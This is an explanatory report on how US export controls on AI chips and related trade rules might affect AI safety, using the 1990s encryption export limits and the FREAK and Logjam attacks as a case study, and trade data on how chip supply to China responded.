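# Tracing the downstream safety effects of AI export controls and trade rules

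## The measures, and the steps between a rule and a safety outcome

An export control is a legal requirement to get a licence before sending goods, software or technical knowledge to a given country, company or person. Governments have long applied such controls to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to keep those chips from China. Trade law also affects AI through tariffs, import bans and clauses in trade agreements that limit what regulators may require of software makers.

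These measures affect AI safety only indirectly. A licence requirement changes who can buy a chip, but whether anyone ends up safer depends on what developers then build, who uses it and what goes wrong. A safety outcome here means a change in harm, or in the probability of harm, from accidents, misuse, insecure systems or loss of control of AI.

### Who controls what

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on dual-use goods. It can require a licence based on the item (any chip above a certain performance), the recipient (a company on its blacklist, the Entity List) or the use (a chip bound for a supercomputer). Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over items that foreign firms make with US technology, software or equipment, even if those items never enter the United States. In 2020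 it widened that rule to cover any firm making chips for the Chinese company Huawei with such tools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export (a "deemed export"), so a chip design firm in California may need a licence to show drawings to one of its own foreign engineers.

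Export controls and trade rules can target any stage of AI production. The earliest targets are chip design software and chipmaking machines, especially the lithography equipment that prints circuits on silicon. Next are the chips and the servers that hold them. BIS ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 and H200 can each perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8).

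A company that cannot import chips may still get computing power by renting time on chips in a data centre abroad, a practice known as remote access. Diversion, which means moving the chips themselves to a prohibited user through a third party or country, is a separate problem with a different remedy.

Models come last in the supply chain. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, and a government can require a licence to export them. This does little to control an open-weight model, whose developer has already published the weights for anyone to run and modify. A government can also restrict access to a model that people use over the internet without holding its weights, as a June 2026 restriction on models from the developer Anthropic did.

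### The US controls from 2022 to early 2026

The first broad controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, when BIS released an interim final rule on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). An interim final rule can take effect before officials have dealt with public comments. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then made two models for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips to stay below the rule's thresholds.

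BIS responded on 17 October 2023 with new rules, which appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 25 October. The chip rule took effect on 17 November. BIS stopped using the speed of links between chips as a test and added a "performance density" threshold, meant to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one, according to the legal-news site Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, and to companies headquartered in China wherever their offices are. BIS restated that last point in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), evidently because some firms still had doubts about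 it. A companion rule of October 2023 covered chipmaking equipment, and BIS tightened the controls on equipment again in December 2024, along with those on the fast memory that AI chips need.

The most ambitious measure was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office. It set a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with an exception for 18 allies, caps for most other countries and a presumption of denial for China, Russia and others under embargo. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, needed no licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The rule also introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed-weight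 models, whose developers do not release the weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. That month the Trump administration told BIS officials not to enforce it and left the older controls in place, as Mondaq (2025) reported. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for the next eighteen months.

BIS then loosened its policy on chip sales to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published and in force on 15 January 2026, it began reviewing applications to sell H200-class chips there case by case instead of presuming denial. Its conditions include that the exports not take foundry capacity away from products for American customers, that the recipient have adequate security procedures, and that an independent US laboratory verify the chip's performance. A congressional committee later released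 data showing that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. This figure counts approvals, not deliveries, and comes through a news aggregator, HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

### The rule of November 2026

Under these measures, Chinese companies could not buy the best chips without a licence, but it appeared that they could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS announced an interim final rule on remote access on 15 November 2026. The rule went on public display on 16 November and was published in the Federal Register, with immediate effect, on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

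Its central provision concerns data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The companies in question are those with a headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS gave no translation of the threshold into hardware, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) worked it out:

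| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The five-rack threshold is low. It is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy in a year without a licence, although the threshold applies to access to computing power and the rule's limit to annual purchases.

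Splitting the work between sites does not avoid the limit, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres" that share workloads. Renting to a firm in a permitted country also counts if that firm trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre will not say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The requirement still applies after the hardware is delivered, so an operator that switches existing chips to Chinese customers may need a licence at that point. Data centres that already served such customers in significant volume have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

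A second provision, aimed at diversion, now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, and BIS can add more countries. BIS reviews these applications case by case, and one factor is how well the destination country polices its own exports. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes separate terms for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities.

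The exemptions matter as much as the prohibitions:

- Recipients in the five countries need no licence if they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters in the United States, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. This exemption does not carry over to the data-centre provision, which applies to American operators abroad like anyone else.
- Computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or posts for a user, is exempt once the supplier has filed details with BIS. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes.
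- Data centres inside the United States fall outside the rule's terms, since chips installed there have never left the country.

The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, and with it the licence category for model weights.

The legal basis for all this is unclear. BIS had earlier advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it wider powers over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS maintains that a 2023 control already covered chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and it has invited firms that read that control more narrowly to report themselves.

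### Tariffs, import bans and source code

Tariffs change the price of chips and servers, and tariff negotiations have also affected export controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reportedly held back actions against China during the 2025 tariff talks, and in July of that year it lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets. A forecast of a control's effects therefore has to allow for the chance that negotiators will give it up in a trade deal.

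The US can also restrict imports. A 2019 executive order authorised BIS to prohibit imports of information technology from suppliers controlled by foreign adversaries (*Info Tech Import Review and Restriction Procedures Updated*, from the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). BIS has also raised the possibility of import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Some trade agreements contain source-code clauses, in which governments promise not to demand a foreign firm's code as a condition of market access. These clauses can limit what a safety regulator can inspect.

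### What the rules are for

The declared aim of the controls is national security. In its statement on the October 2023 rules, BIS spoke of restricting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". BIS (2026) said the November 2026 rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and to promote American technology abroad without letting others exploit it against US security. Beyond these official aims, the Congressional Research Service identifies a commercial and strategic motive, which is to sustain the US lead in chips and AI while slowing China's progress.

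AI safety is not named in any of these aims, though there is some overlap. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies could break the law if the supplier knew the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, which would be a form of misuse. An earlier scheme for pre-approving foreign data centres came closer to a safety aim. BIS presented it as a contribution to the "responsible use" of AI, with high standards of physical and cyber security, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. The November 2026 rule ended both that scheme and the control on weights. The laboratory test in the January 2026 policy is meant to confirm a chip's speed rather than to check safety.

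So any effect on accidents or loss of control would be largely a by-product. BIS therefore has no obvious reason to measure it, though the effect is not necessarily small.

### The five steps

A causal chain is the series of steps by which a measure changes a safety outcome. For export controls and trade rules it has five:

1. The measure: the text, its thresholds and exemptions, and how strictly officials apply it.
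2. Supply: the chips, computing power or models that actually reach developers and users.
3. Models built and released: what developers train, what safeguards they add (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests or resist manipulation), and whether they publish the weights.
4. Use in sectors: which hospitals, banks, software firms or armies run those models, and for what.
5. The safety outcome.

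Each step from one item to the next needs its own evidence. Researchers often measure a proxy, such as chip shipments or benchmark scores, because it is easier to measure than the outcome itself. A fall in chip shipments to China is good evidence about supply but very weak evidence about harm.

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 2,000 H200 chips in Malaysia to train an open-weight model. That comes to about 32 million TPP, well over the threshold, so under the rule's text the data centre needs a licence. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access provided 24% of China's AI computing power, so some loss of supply is plausible if BIS refuses the licence. But a national estimate cannot show how much this developer would lose, because it might turn to Chinese chips, smuggled chips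 or a data centre in the United States. The remaining steps are assumptions. The developer trains a smaller model and publishes it six months late. A company that sells software to hospitals, and would have built on that model, picks a different one. The substitute is harder to manipulate, so fewer patient records leak. If the substitute is instead easier to manipulate, the same refusal leads to more leaks, and an analyst cannot tell which to expect from the licence requirement and the loss of supply alone.

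## Direct, indirect and net effects, tested on the encryption export rules

In the example of the Malaysian data centre, refusing one licence could lead to fewer leaked patient records or more. To judge which, an analyst has to separate the ways the refusal could affect the hospital, estimate the effect of each, and add them up.

The direct effect of a measure is its effect along the path its drafters intended, which for an export control usually means denying an item to its target. Here the developer loses its rented chips and publishes a smaller model, later than it otherwise would have. An indirect effect passes through the response of other firms, states or users. For example, a rival might release a model to fill the gap, or the hospital's software supplier might switch to a product with weaker safeguards. The net effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, compared with what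 would have happened without the measure rather than with the situation before it. Leaks might rise in 2027 because more hospitals adopt AI, and a rule that slowed the rise would still look like a failure in a before-and-after comparison.

Statisticians use "direct" and "indirect" differently. In mediation analysis, a method for splitting the effect of a cause into parts, the analyst chooses an intermediate variable (the mediator). The part of the effect that passes through the mediator is "indirect" and the remainder is "direct". With one mediator and straight-line relations there are two equations:

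*M* = *aX* + error

*Y* = *c′X* + *bM* + error

*X* stands for the measure, *M* for the mediator and *Y* for the outcome. The indirect effect is *a* × *b*, the direct effect is *c′*, and the total is *c′* + *ab*. If *M* is the supply of chips, a statistician would call the whole denial path indirect, since it runs through that supply. Adding another mediator also tends to change the statistician's direct effect. If someone measured every step, the direct effect would fall to zero, because a licence requirement can lead to a leaked patient record only through intermediate steps. In the policy sense, the label depends on whose behaviour carries the effect, so measuring more steps does not change it.

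### The path formula

The arithmetic carries over all the same. Give each link an effect size, meaning how much the next quantity changes when the one before it changes by one unit. Then the effect along one path is the product of its link effects, and the net effect is the sum over all paths:

effect along a path = *b*₁ × *b*₂ × … × *b*ₖ

net effect = path 1 + path 2 + … + path *n*

In an invented example, a rule denies a developer 1,000 chips. Every 1,000 chips would have let it release two more open-weight models a year, each leading to 20 leaks of patient records. Counting chips in thousands, the direct effect is −1 × 2 × 20, or 40 fewer leaks a year. But for every 1,000 chips the developer loses, a rival abroad releases one extra model a year, and the rival's models are easier to manipulate and lead to 50 leaks each. This indirect effect is −1 × −1 × 50, or 50 more leaks a year. The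 net effect is ten more leaks a year, even though the rule kept the chips from its target as intended.

The formula is useful mainly for keeping track of which quantities someone has to estimate. It also shows that a path has no effect if any one of its links has none, however strong the others are. Using it to calculate real effects requires assumptions that fit export controls poorly.

It assumes that each link is roughly linear, so the thousandth chip matters as much as the first. A developer with 100,000 chips would barely notice losing 1,000, while one with 1,500 might have to abandon a training run. It also assumes that the paths do not interact. They probably would in the invented example, because a hospital needs only one model for a given job, and the rival's model does more damage if the other developer's model is missing.

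Multiplying averages can also suggest an effect where there is none. Suppose half of all developers lose chips under a rule, and the other half supply all the hospitals. The average loss of chips and the average use in hospitals are both well above zero, but the rule has no effect on hospitals by this path, because the developers that lose chips don't supply any.

Finally, the sum gives the net effect only if it includes every path that matters and the effects run one way, and neither is a safe assumption. Nvidia responded to the 2022 thresholds with new chips, and BIS then set new thresholds to cover them, so the measure was partly a result of its own effects. Errors in the link estimates also compound along a path.

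### What to measure, and how well

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, uses misinformation to show how much a proxy can differ from a safety outcome. A test can measure how often a model produces false statements, but that rate is a proxy for the safety outcome, which is the harm to people whom the falsehoods mislead. That harm also depends on who uses the model, whether the application labels its output as machine-made, and whether fact-checkers or trusted sources of information exist. The paper therefore proposes evaluating a model's capabilities, people's interaction with it and its wider effects on society. According to the paper, a capability test can give early warning of harm but does not assess the harm itself.

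The proxies in export controls are even further from safety outcomes. TPP measures the speed of a chip. To connect that to safety, an analyst has to assume that faster chips make more capable models and that more capable models do more harm (or less). *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) disputes even the link from computing power to capability. It criticizes a US reporting requirement for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, on the grounds that developers can build equally capable replicas of existing large models with far fewer operations. This is a good argument against treating a fixed threshold as a measure of danger, since the threshold will mean less each year. It is a weaker argument against the link itself, because a developer with more chips may still gain from them today even if others can copy last year's model with less computing power.

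Evidence for a link can meet one of three standards. The lowest is a plausible story, like the hospital example, which describes a mechanism without showing that it operated. The next is a measured association. An analyst might find that developers with fewer chips release models with weaker safeguards, but those developers may also be younger or poorer, or face laxer laws, and any of these could explain the weaker safeguards. The highest standard is an effect identified by comparing what happened with a counterfactual, which is a credible estimate of what would have happened without the policy.

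Legal thresholds may not provide good counterfactuals, because data centre operators know where a threshold is and can choose to stay below it or go above it, much as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800. An analyst could compare data centres that give Chinese companies slightly more than 12 million TPP with others that give them slightly less, but couldn't assume that the two groups are otherwise alike.

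To show that a rule leads to harm, an analyst needs evidence for every step between them. If the analyst has identified four effects but only assumed the fifth, the claim about harm is plausible but unproven.

### The encryption rules

The US encryption export rules of the 1990s are a good test of these ideas because researchers eventually traced one of the rules' indirect effects from the legal text to a danger on the live internet.

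Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possibilities an eavesdropper has to try. The United States classed most encryption software as a munition, and a company needed a State Department licence to export it. Mass-market software could qualify for the Commerce Department's lighter controls under conditions listed in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress. The software had to encrypt messages with one of two named algorithms and a 40-bit key. If it used public-key encryption to exchange those message keys, the public key could be no longer than 512 bits. The software also had to prevent users from altering either mechanism. The State Department checked each product by sending the vendor test data and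 a key, then comparing the product's output with the known answer.

The Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The figure was certainly low. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with a single computer that cost $83,000.

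According to the Council, the rules were mainly meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, so that US intelligence agencies could go on reading foreign communications, and to give the government a way to watch and influence what companies developed. The authorities knew that weak encryption had drawbacks, and they exempted products for banking because they considered the integrity of the financial system worth protecting.

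### The direct effect

Supporters and critics disagreed about whether the rules kept strong encryption away from the people whose messages the agencies wanted to read. Supporters pointed out that much intercepted traffic was still unencrypted. Critics pointed to a survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems, which by March 1996 had found 1,181 American and foreign encryption products.

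The National Research Council thought both sides were partly right. The rules had clearly reduced foreign sales of American products, and few foreign vendors offered general-purpose software with encryption built in. But major powers wrote their own encryption, and hardly anyone in the United States used encryption, although Americans could legally buy any product. The lack of encryption abroad might therefore have come from the rules or from general indifference to security, and the Council guessed that it came from both.

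This is a measured association with a comparison group, but the comparison group was contaminated because the rules had also weakened the software that Americans used. Netscape, then a leading maker of web browsers, sold a version with strong encryption in US shops but offered a weaker one for download, because people abroad could download it too. Most American users downloaded the weaker version. Microsoft shipped its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide with a 40-bit module. Domestic users could replace the module, but the Council expected that they often would not. American software companies made about half their sales abroad, and the cost of marketing and supporting two versions was often more than domestic sales could cover.

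The export rules therefore partly caused the low use of strong encryption in America, so comparing America with the rest of the world would tend to understate their effect.

The Council also heard of one case of actual loss. Intruders at a multinational company's customer-support office in China had apparently copied paper documents and computer files. File encryption would have limited the damage, but the site belonged to a Chinese company and the export rules hampered the use of encryption there. Encryption would not have protected the paper documents, and a single case from a company's own account cannot show how often such losses occurred.

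### The modes that outlived the rules

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* lists the stages in which the government relaxed the rules. In late 1996 the President moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. In 1998 the administration relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally, and on stronger ones for certain buyers such as insurance companies. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most users after a technical review, except in countries it classed as terrorist states. The regulations followed in 2000.

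By then the old limits were part of the web's basic software. Browsers and web servers protect their traffic with a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS), formerly SSL. At the start of each connection, the two sides agree on a set of algorithms that both support. The designers of the early versions included some deliberately weak sets, with "EXPORT" in their names, to satisfy the export rules. A later version of TLS dropped these export-grade sets, and the main browsers stopped offering them. But the code remained in many of the software libraries that browsers and servers use, and many servers still accepted the weak sets to support old clients that hardly anyone used.

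On 3 March 2015 researchers announced an attack they called FREAK, which Karthikeyan Bhargavan, of the French research institute INRIA, had discovered with colleagues. Bugs in many widely used programs let an attacker who could intercept a connection make both sides use a 512-bit export-grade key, even though the browser had never asked for one. Such a key had been a serious obstacle in the early 1990s, but by 2015 anyone could break one within hours on rented computers.

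Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the public internet daily for servers that still accepted the weak keys. In their figures, "HTTPS" means web traffic protected by TLS, and the top million domains come from a ranking of the most visited websites.

| Servers that accepted export-grade keys | 3 March 2015 | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| All HTTPS servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
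| HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| HTTPS servers at the top million domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

A week after the announcement, the list still included the websites of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the University of Michigan.

A second attack, Logjam, became public later that year. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys, and exploited a flaw in the design of TLS itself, whereas FREAK had exploited bugs in particular programs. When the researchers who discovered Logjam scanned the top million domains in March 2015, 8.4% of the HTTPS sites still accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman. Their paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, reports that 82% of vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit parameters. An attacker could therefore do a week of computing once and then break individual connections to those servers in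 about a minute each. The researchers calculated that they could compromise connections to 7% of the top million sites.

These percentages are shares of servers, so they don't measure how much web traffic was at risk or how many people were harmed. An attacker also needed a position between the user and the site, and FREAK worked only if the user's browser had the bug. That condition was fairly easy to meet, since Durumeric and colleagues listed Internet Explorer, Safari, Opera and several versions of Chrome as vulnerable, but Firefox users were safe unless another program on their computer interfered. The FREAK researchers built a working demonstration of the attack, which establishes that the probability of harm rose. That counts as a safety outcome, but the size of the increase is unknown, and the share of servers is only another proxy for it.

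### Why researchers could trace it

The export rules capped public keys at 512 bits. Designers gave the weak modes 512-bit keys to comply with that cap, and named the modes for export. Without the rules, the web would have had no export-grade modes, because there would have been nothing for them to comply with. The key length and the names are evidence for this counterfactual that a comparison of countries could not provide.

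It also helped that web servers respond to anyone who contacts them, so a university team could survey the whole public internet without a subpoena or any company's cooperation.

Other effects of the same rules left no such trace. A foreign buyer who could not get a strong American product might have bought a local one instead. The National Research Council examined brochures for foreign encryption products and found some alarming designs, including a British product that allowed single-character keys. The Council had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average, so the switch could have made the buyer more or less secure. An investigator who later examined a break-in would have found only a badly designed British product, and nothing connecting it to US law.

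Even for the path it identifies, the signature shows only where the weak modes came from, not why they lasted fifteen years after the government dropped the policy. They lasted because library maintainers kept old code and administrators never changed their settings. The FREAK bugs were programming errors, for which the government was hardly to blame. The export rules were a necessary but not sufficient cause of the danger, and scans can't determine how much of the blame they deserve.

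The path formula also fails for FREAK. The attack needed both a server that still accepted an export-grade mode and a browser that mishandled such a mode, and both were left over from the same rules. An analyst who estimated the two paths separately would have found no effect along either and wrongly concluded that the total effect was zero.

The case also doesn't show the rules' net effect. The benefits were the intelligence that US agencies gained from weak foreign encryption and whatever harm that intelligence prevented, but most of this is secret. The harms were weaker products for American users in the 1990s, an unknown number of losses like the one in China, and the exposure that lasted until 2015. Researchers have convincingly identified the cause of that exposure, but they have not measured the harm it did. FREAK and Logjam alone therefore don't show that the encryption rules did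 more harm than good.

### What the experts of the 1990s predicted

The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that US policy should promote the widespread use of encryption. Its panel of 20 academics, lawyers and computer entrepreneurs also called for looser export controls, which Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* described as surprising. The panel argued in part that attackers look for the weakest point. If the rules made encryption weak abroad, attackers would strike there and harm American companies that exchanged information with foreign partners.

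This prediction got the direction of the effect right and the mechanism roughly right. Its account of where the weakness lay did not fit 2015, when people everywhere used the vulnerable software, including on the Senate's website. The timing also differed, because the Council was describing the harm from weak products while companies were still shipping them, whereas FREAK endangered people whose browsers no longer offered the weak modes.

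Cryptographers came closer to predicting the technical problem. In 1996 David Wagner and Bruce Schneier analysed SSL 3.0 and described attacks that confused one method of key exchange with another, which is close to what happened in FREAK and Logjam. So before the government relaxed the rules, experts had warned that weak exports would end up harming American users and that SSL could confuse one mode with another. Anyone who combined the two warnings could have roughly foreseen the later danger, but could hardly have predicted when someone would find the flaw or how many servers would still be exposed.

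That is a modest success for predicting effects in advance, but it looks better in hindsight than it was. Among all the warnings about the encryption rules, these are easy to pick out now because they came true.

### AI effects that would leave a signature

Some effects of the AI chip controls can be traced through the thresholds in the rules. Nvidia slowed the H800's chip-to-chip links to fit the 2022 thresholds, so a developer that reports training a model on H800s has documented a path from the rule to the chip to the model. Tracing the effects from the model to its users and any harm would still need other evidence.

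The November 2026 rule may leave similar evidence. Since it takes 758 H100s to pass the 12 million TPP threshold, Chinese companies' rentals abroad may start to cluster at 757. If they do, the rule is almost certainly the reason, because 757 chips has no other significance. Economists call this pattern bunching and use it to detect responses to tax thresholds. But while anyone can query a web server to find its encryption modes, outsiders can't look up data centres' rental contracts in the same way, so BIS and the cloud companies would see the pattern long before an outside researcher could.

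Documents can also provide evidence of cause. If a software company refuses to show a regulator its source code and cites a clause in a trade agreement, the company itself has named the cause of its refusal.

The most important effects on safety mostly don't leave a number that matches a threshold in the rule. For example, a developer short of chips might cut back on safety testing, a rival might hurry a release, or a hospital supplier might settle for a model that is easier to manipulate. A model with poor safeguards looks the same whether its developer lacked chips, money or interest. To attribute such effects to a rule, researchers need the kind of comparison groups that the encryption debate lacked.

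Open-weight models make downstream effects harder to trace because they can stay in use after a rule ends, as the export-grade encryption modes did. If the chip controls lead someone to publish a badly safeguarded model in 2027, copies may still be in use in 2040, and nothing in the weights will show that the controls led to its release.

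## How the supply of chips responds to a control

Governments record cross-border trade every month, so the supply of chips is the best-measured link in the causal chain. These records show that American chip sales to China fell after the US imposed controls, while other countries sold China far more chipmaking machines. The records are much less informative about AI chips because customs codes group them with many other products.

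### What the export records show

The broadest study of these records is *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. It covers monthly exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Malaysia and Taiwan between January 2017 and August 2024, and matches them with four waves of US controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. It leaves out additions to the Entity List, which affect sales only to the named companies.

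The study covers 32 product codes: 17 for chipmaking equipment, 13 for chips and other finished products, and 2 for wafers, the thin discs on which factories build chips. The 2020 wave affected one chip code, and the August 2022 wave affected five. The last two waves each affected 11 of the 13 finished-product codes and 5 of the 17 equipment codes. Earlier waves affected no equipment codes.

The pandemic pushed chip demand up and then down worldwide, so comparing exports before and after each rule would not isolate the rule's effect. Bonnet and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one, and made two such comparisons at once. In an invented example, exports of controlled chips to China fall by 30%, while exports of the same chips to other countries fall by 10%, a gap of 20 points. Exports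 of uncontrolled products to China also fall by 5%, while exports of those products elsewhere hold steady, so 5 points of the gap probably come from generally weaker Chinese demand. The remaining 15 points are the estimated effect of the control.

The design is "staggered" because the US began controlling different products in different months. In their month-by-month estimates, Bonnet and colleagues compared each newly controlled product only with products that the US never controlled or had not yet controlled. A product controlled two years earlier would be a poor comparison because trade in it might still be adjusting.

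They estimated these changes in exports to China:

| Exporter | Chipmaking equipment | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No clear change | −21.6% |
| European Union | +139% | No clear change |
| Japan | +65% | −16% |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| South Korea | No clear change | No clear change |
| Malaysia | No clear change | No clear change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |
| All except the United States | +66.2% | No clear change |

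The rise in equipment sales is more certain than the fall for American chips. Equipment sales rose by about $11.5 billion a year, and the 95% range for the percentage increase is roughly 38% to 100%. For American chips, the 95% range runs from a 39% fall to no change. A second calculation, which counts only months with some trade, gives a larger and more precisely estimated fall of 36%.

Taiwan is the exception among the other exporters. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to its close ties with American chip designers, which make its firms more likely to comply with US rules. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, produces Nvidia's chips.

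Equipment sales from the other exporters rose only a little at first and much more after about eight months. Their chip sales rose for a few months and then fell. A study that ended six months after a rule would have missed most of the increase in equipment sales and got the direction of the change in chip sales wrong.

### New suppliers or early purchases

Chinese chipmakers may have replaced American machines with European and Japanese ones, in which case the control failed to deny them the machines. Or they may have bought early to stockpile, because they expected Europe and Japan to introduce their own controls. The control may then still work once the stockpiled machines are used up or wear out.

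The dates give some support to stockpiling as an explanation for the lag. The US first controlled the equipment in October 2022, and an eight-month lag runs to June 2023. Japan had published draft controls on 31 March 2023 but didn't enforce them until 23 July, and the Dutch controls took effect on 1 September. The lag may therefore partly reflect a rush to buy before these deadlines, although Bonnet and colleagues interpret it as a sign of lasting changes in supply.

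Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, tried to separate the rush from the effect of the US rules of October 2022. Using trade data up to September 2023, he estimated a separate effect for the months from April 2023, when Dutch and Japanese equipment exports to China jumped. After he allowed for that jump, the US rules appeared to have reduced Dutch exports but had no clear effect on Japanese ones. He suggests this is because Dutch machines contain more American technology and so fall under US rules more often.

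His data stop just as the Dutch controls begin, so they can't show whether the buying ended with the deadline. It probably didn't end at once, because China's total equipment imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier, according to Bonnet and colleagues. In June 2026, however, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported that the combined China sales of three Japanese toolmakers had fallen almost 20% from the previous year. An analyst it quoted attributed the fall to China's own toolmakers, but it could also have happened because factories had already bought what they needed.

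The two studies also disagree about American equipment. Hayakawa found that the October 2022 rules cut US sales to China by 63%, while Bonnet and colleagues found no clear change. Hayakawa used a single code for chipmaking machines. Bonnet and colleagues used more codes and eleven more months of data, during which American sales partly recovered.

The 66.2% figure may be too high, because China was spending heavily on its own chip industry at the time. Its national chip fund had allocated about $48 billion over two phases. If that money went mainly into the kinds of machine the US had just restricted, the method would wrongly count the extra demand as an effect of the controls. Bonnet and colleagues found no diverging trend before the rules, but a surge could have begun at the same time as the rules. When they allowed for changes in Chinese demand across broader product groups, the estimated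 increase fell to about 37%.

The other problem is that the controls may have affected the comparison group. If toolmakers had limited capacity and sent machines to China that they would otherwise have sold elsewhere, the controls also reduced sales elsewhere. The method would then count the same machines twice, once as a gain in China and once as a loss in the comparison group. European equipment exports to the rest of the world did fall from the second half of 2022, but the global slump in chips could also explain that.

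### The effect as a tax

Bonnet and colleagues also converted their results into export-tax equivalents, meaning the tax on exports that would have changed trade by the same amount. The conversion needs a trade elasticity, which is the percentage by which exports fall when their cost rises by 1%:

export-tax equivalent = percentage fall in exports ÷ trade elasticity

With an elasticity of 5, a common value for manufactured goods, the fall in American chip exports corresponds to a tax of 21.6 ÷ 5, or 4.3%. By the same calculation, the rise in other countries' equipment exports corresponds to a subsidy of 13.2%, or 4.5% on the more cautious estimate. These figures depend heavily on the elasticity, which is probably lower if buyers have few substitutes, as with the most advanced chips. With an elasticity of 3, the equivalent tax would be 7.2%.

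The 4.3% tax is low because it is an average over everything in the product codes, most of which China could still buy. The rule bars some chips from China almost completely, and no Chinese developer could have obtained an H100 legally by paying 4.3% more.

A real US import tariff on chips raises costs for data centres in America but does not restrict Chinese buyers. With the same elasticity of 5, a 5% tariff would cut US chip imports by about a quarter if foreign sellers did not lower their prices. Some of those chips would presumably go to data centres in other countries, so the tariff could work against the export controls by moving computing power out of the United States.

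### Where the AI chips are

Customs codes describe goods in broad categories. One of the 32 codes covers "processors and controllers" of every kind, from AI chips to the parts that run a washing machine. If banned chips make up a fifth of the trade in a code, and that trade stops entirely while the rest stays the same, recorded trade falls by 20%. It would fall by the same amount if trade in every kind of chip shrank by a fifth, which would matter far less to an AI developer.

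Hayakawa points out that this mixing biases the estimates towards zero. Buyers who can't get the best chips may also order more of the older ones, which would further hide the loss. He partly addressed this by looking at quantities and prices separately. After October 2022, the quantity of American processors going to China fell by 56%, with no clear change in their average price.

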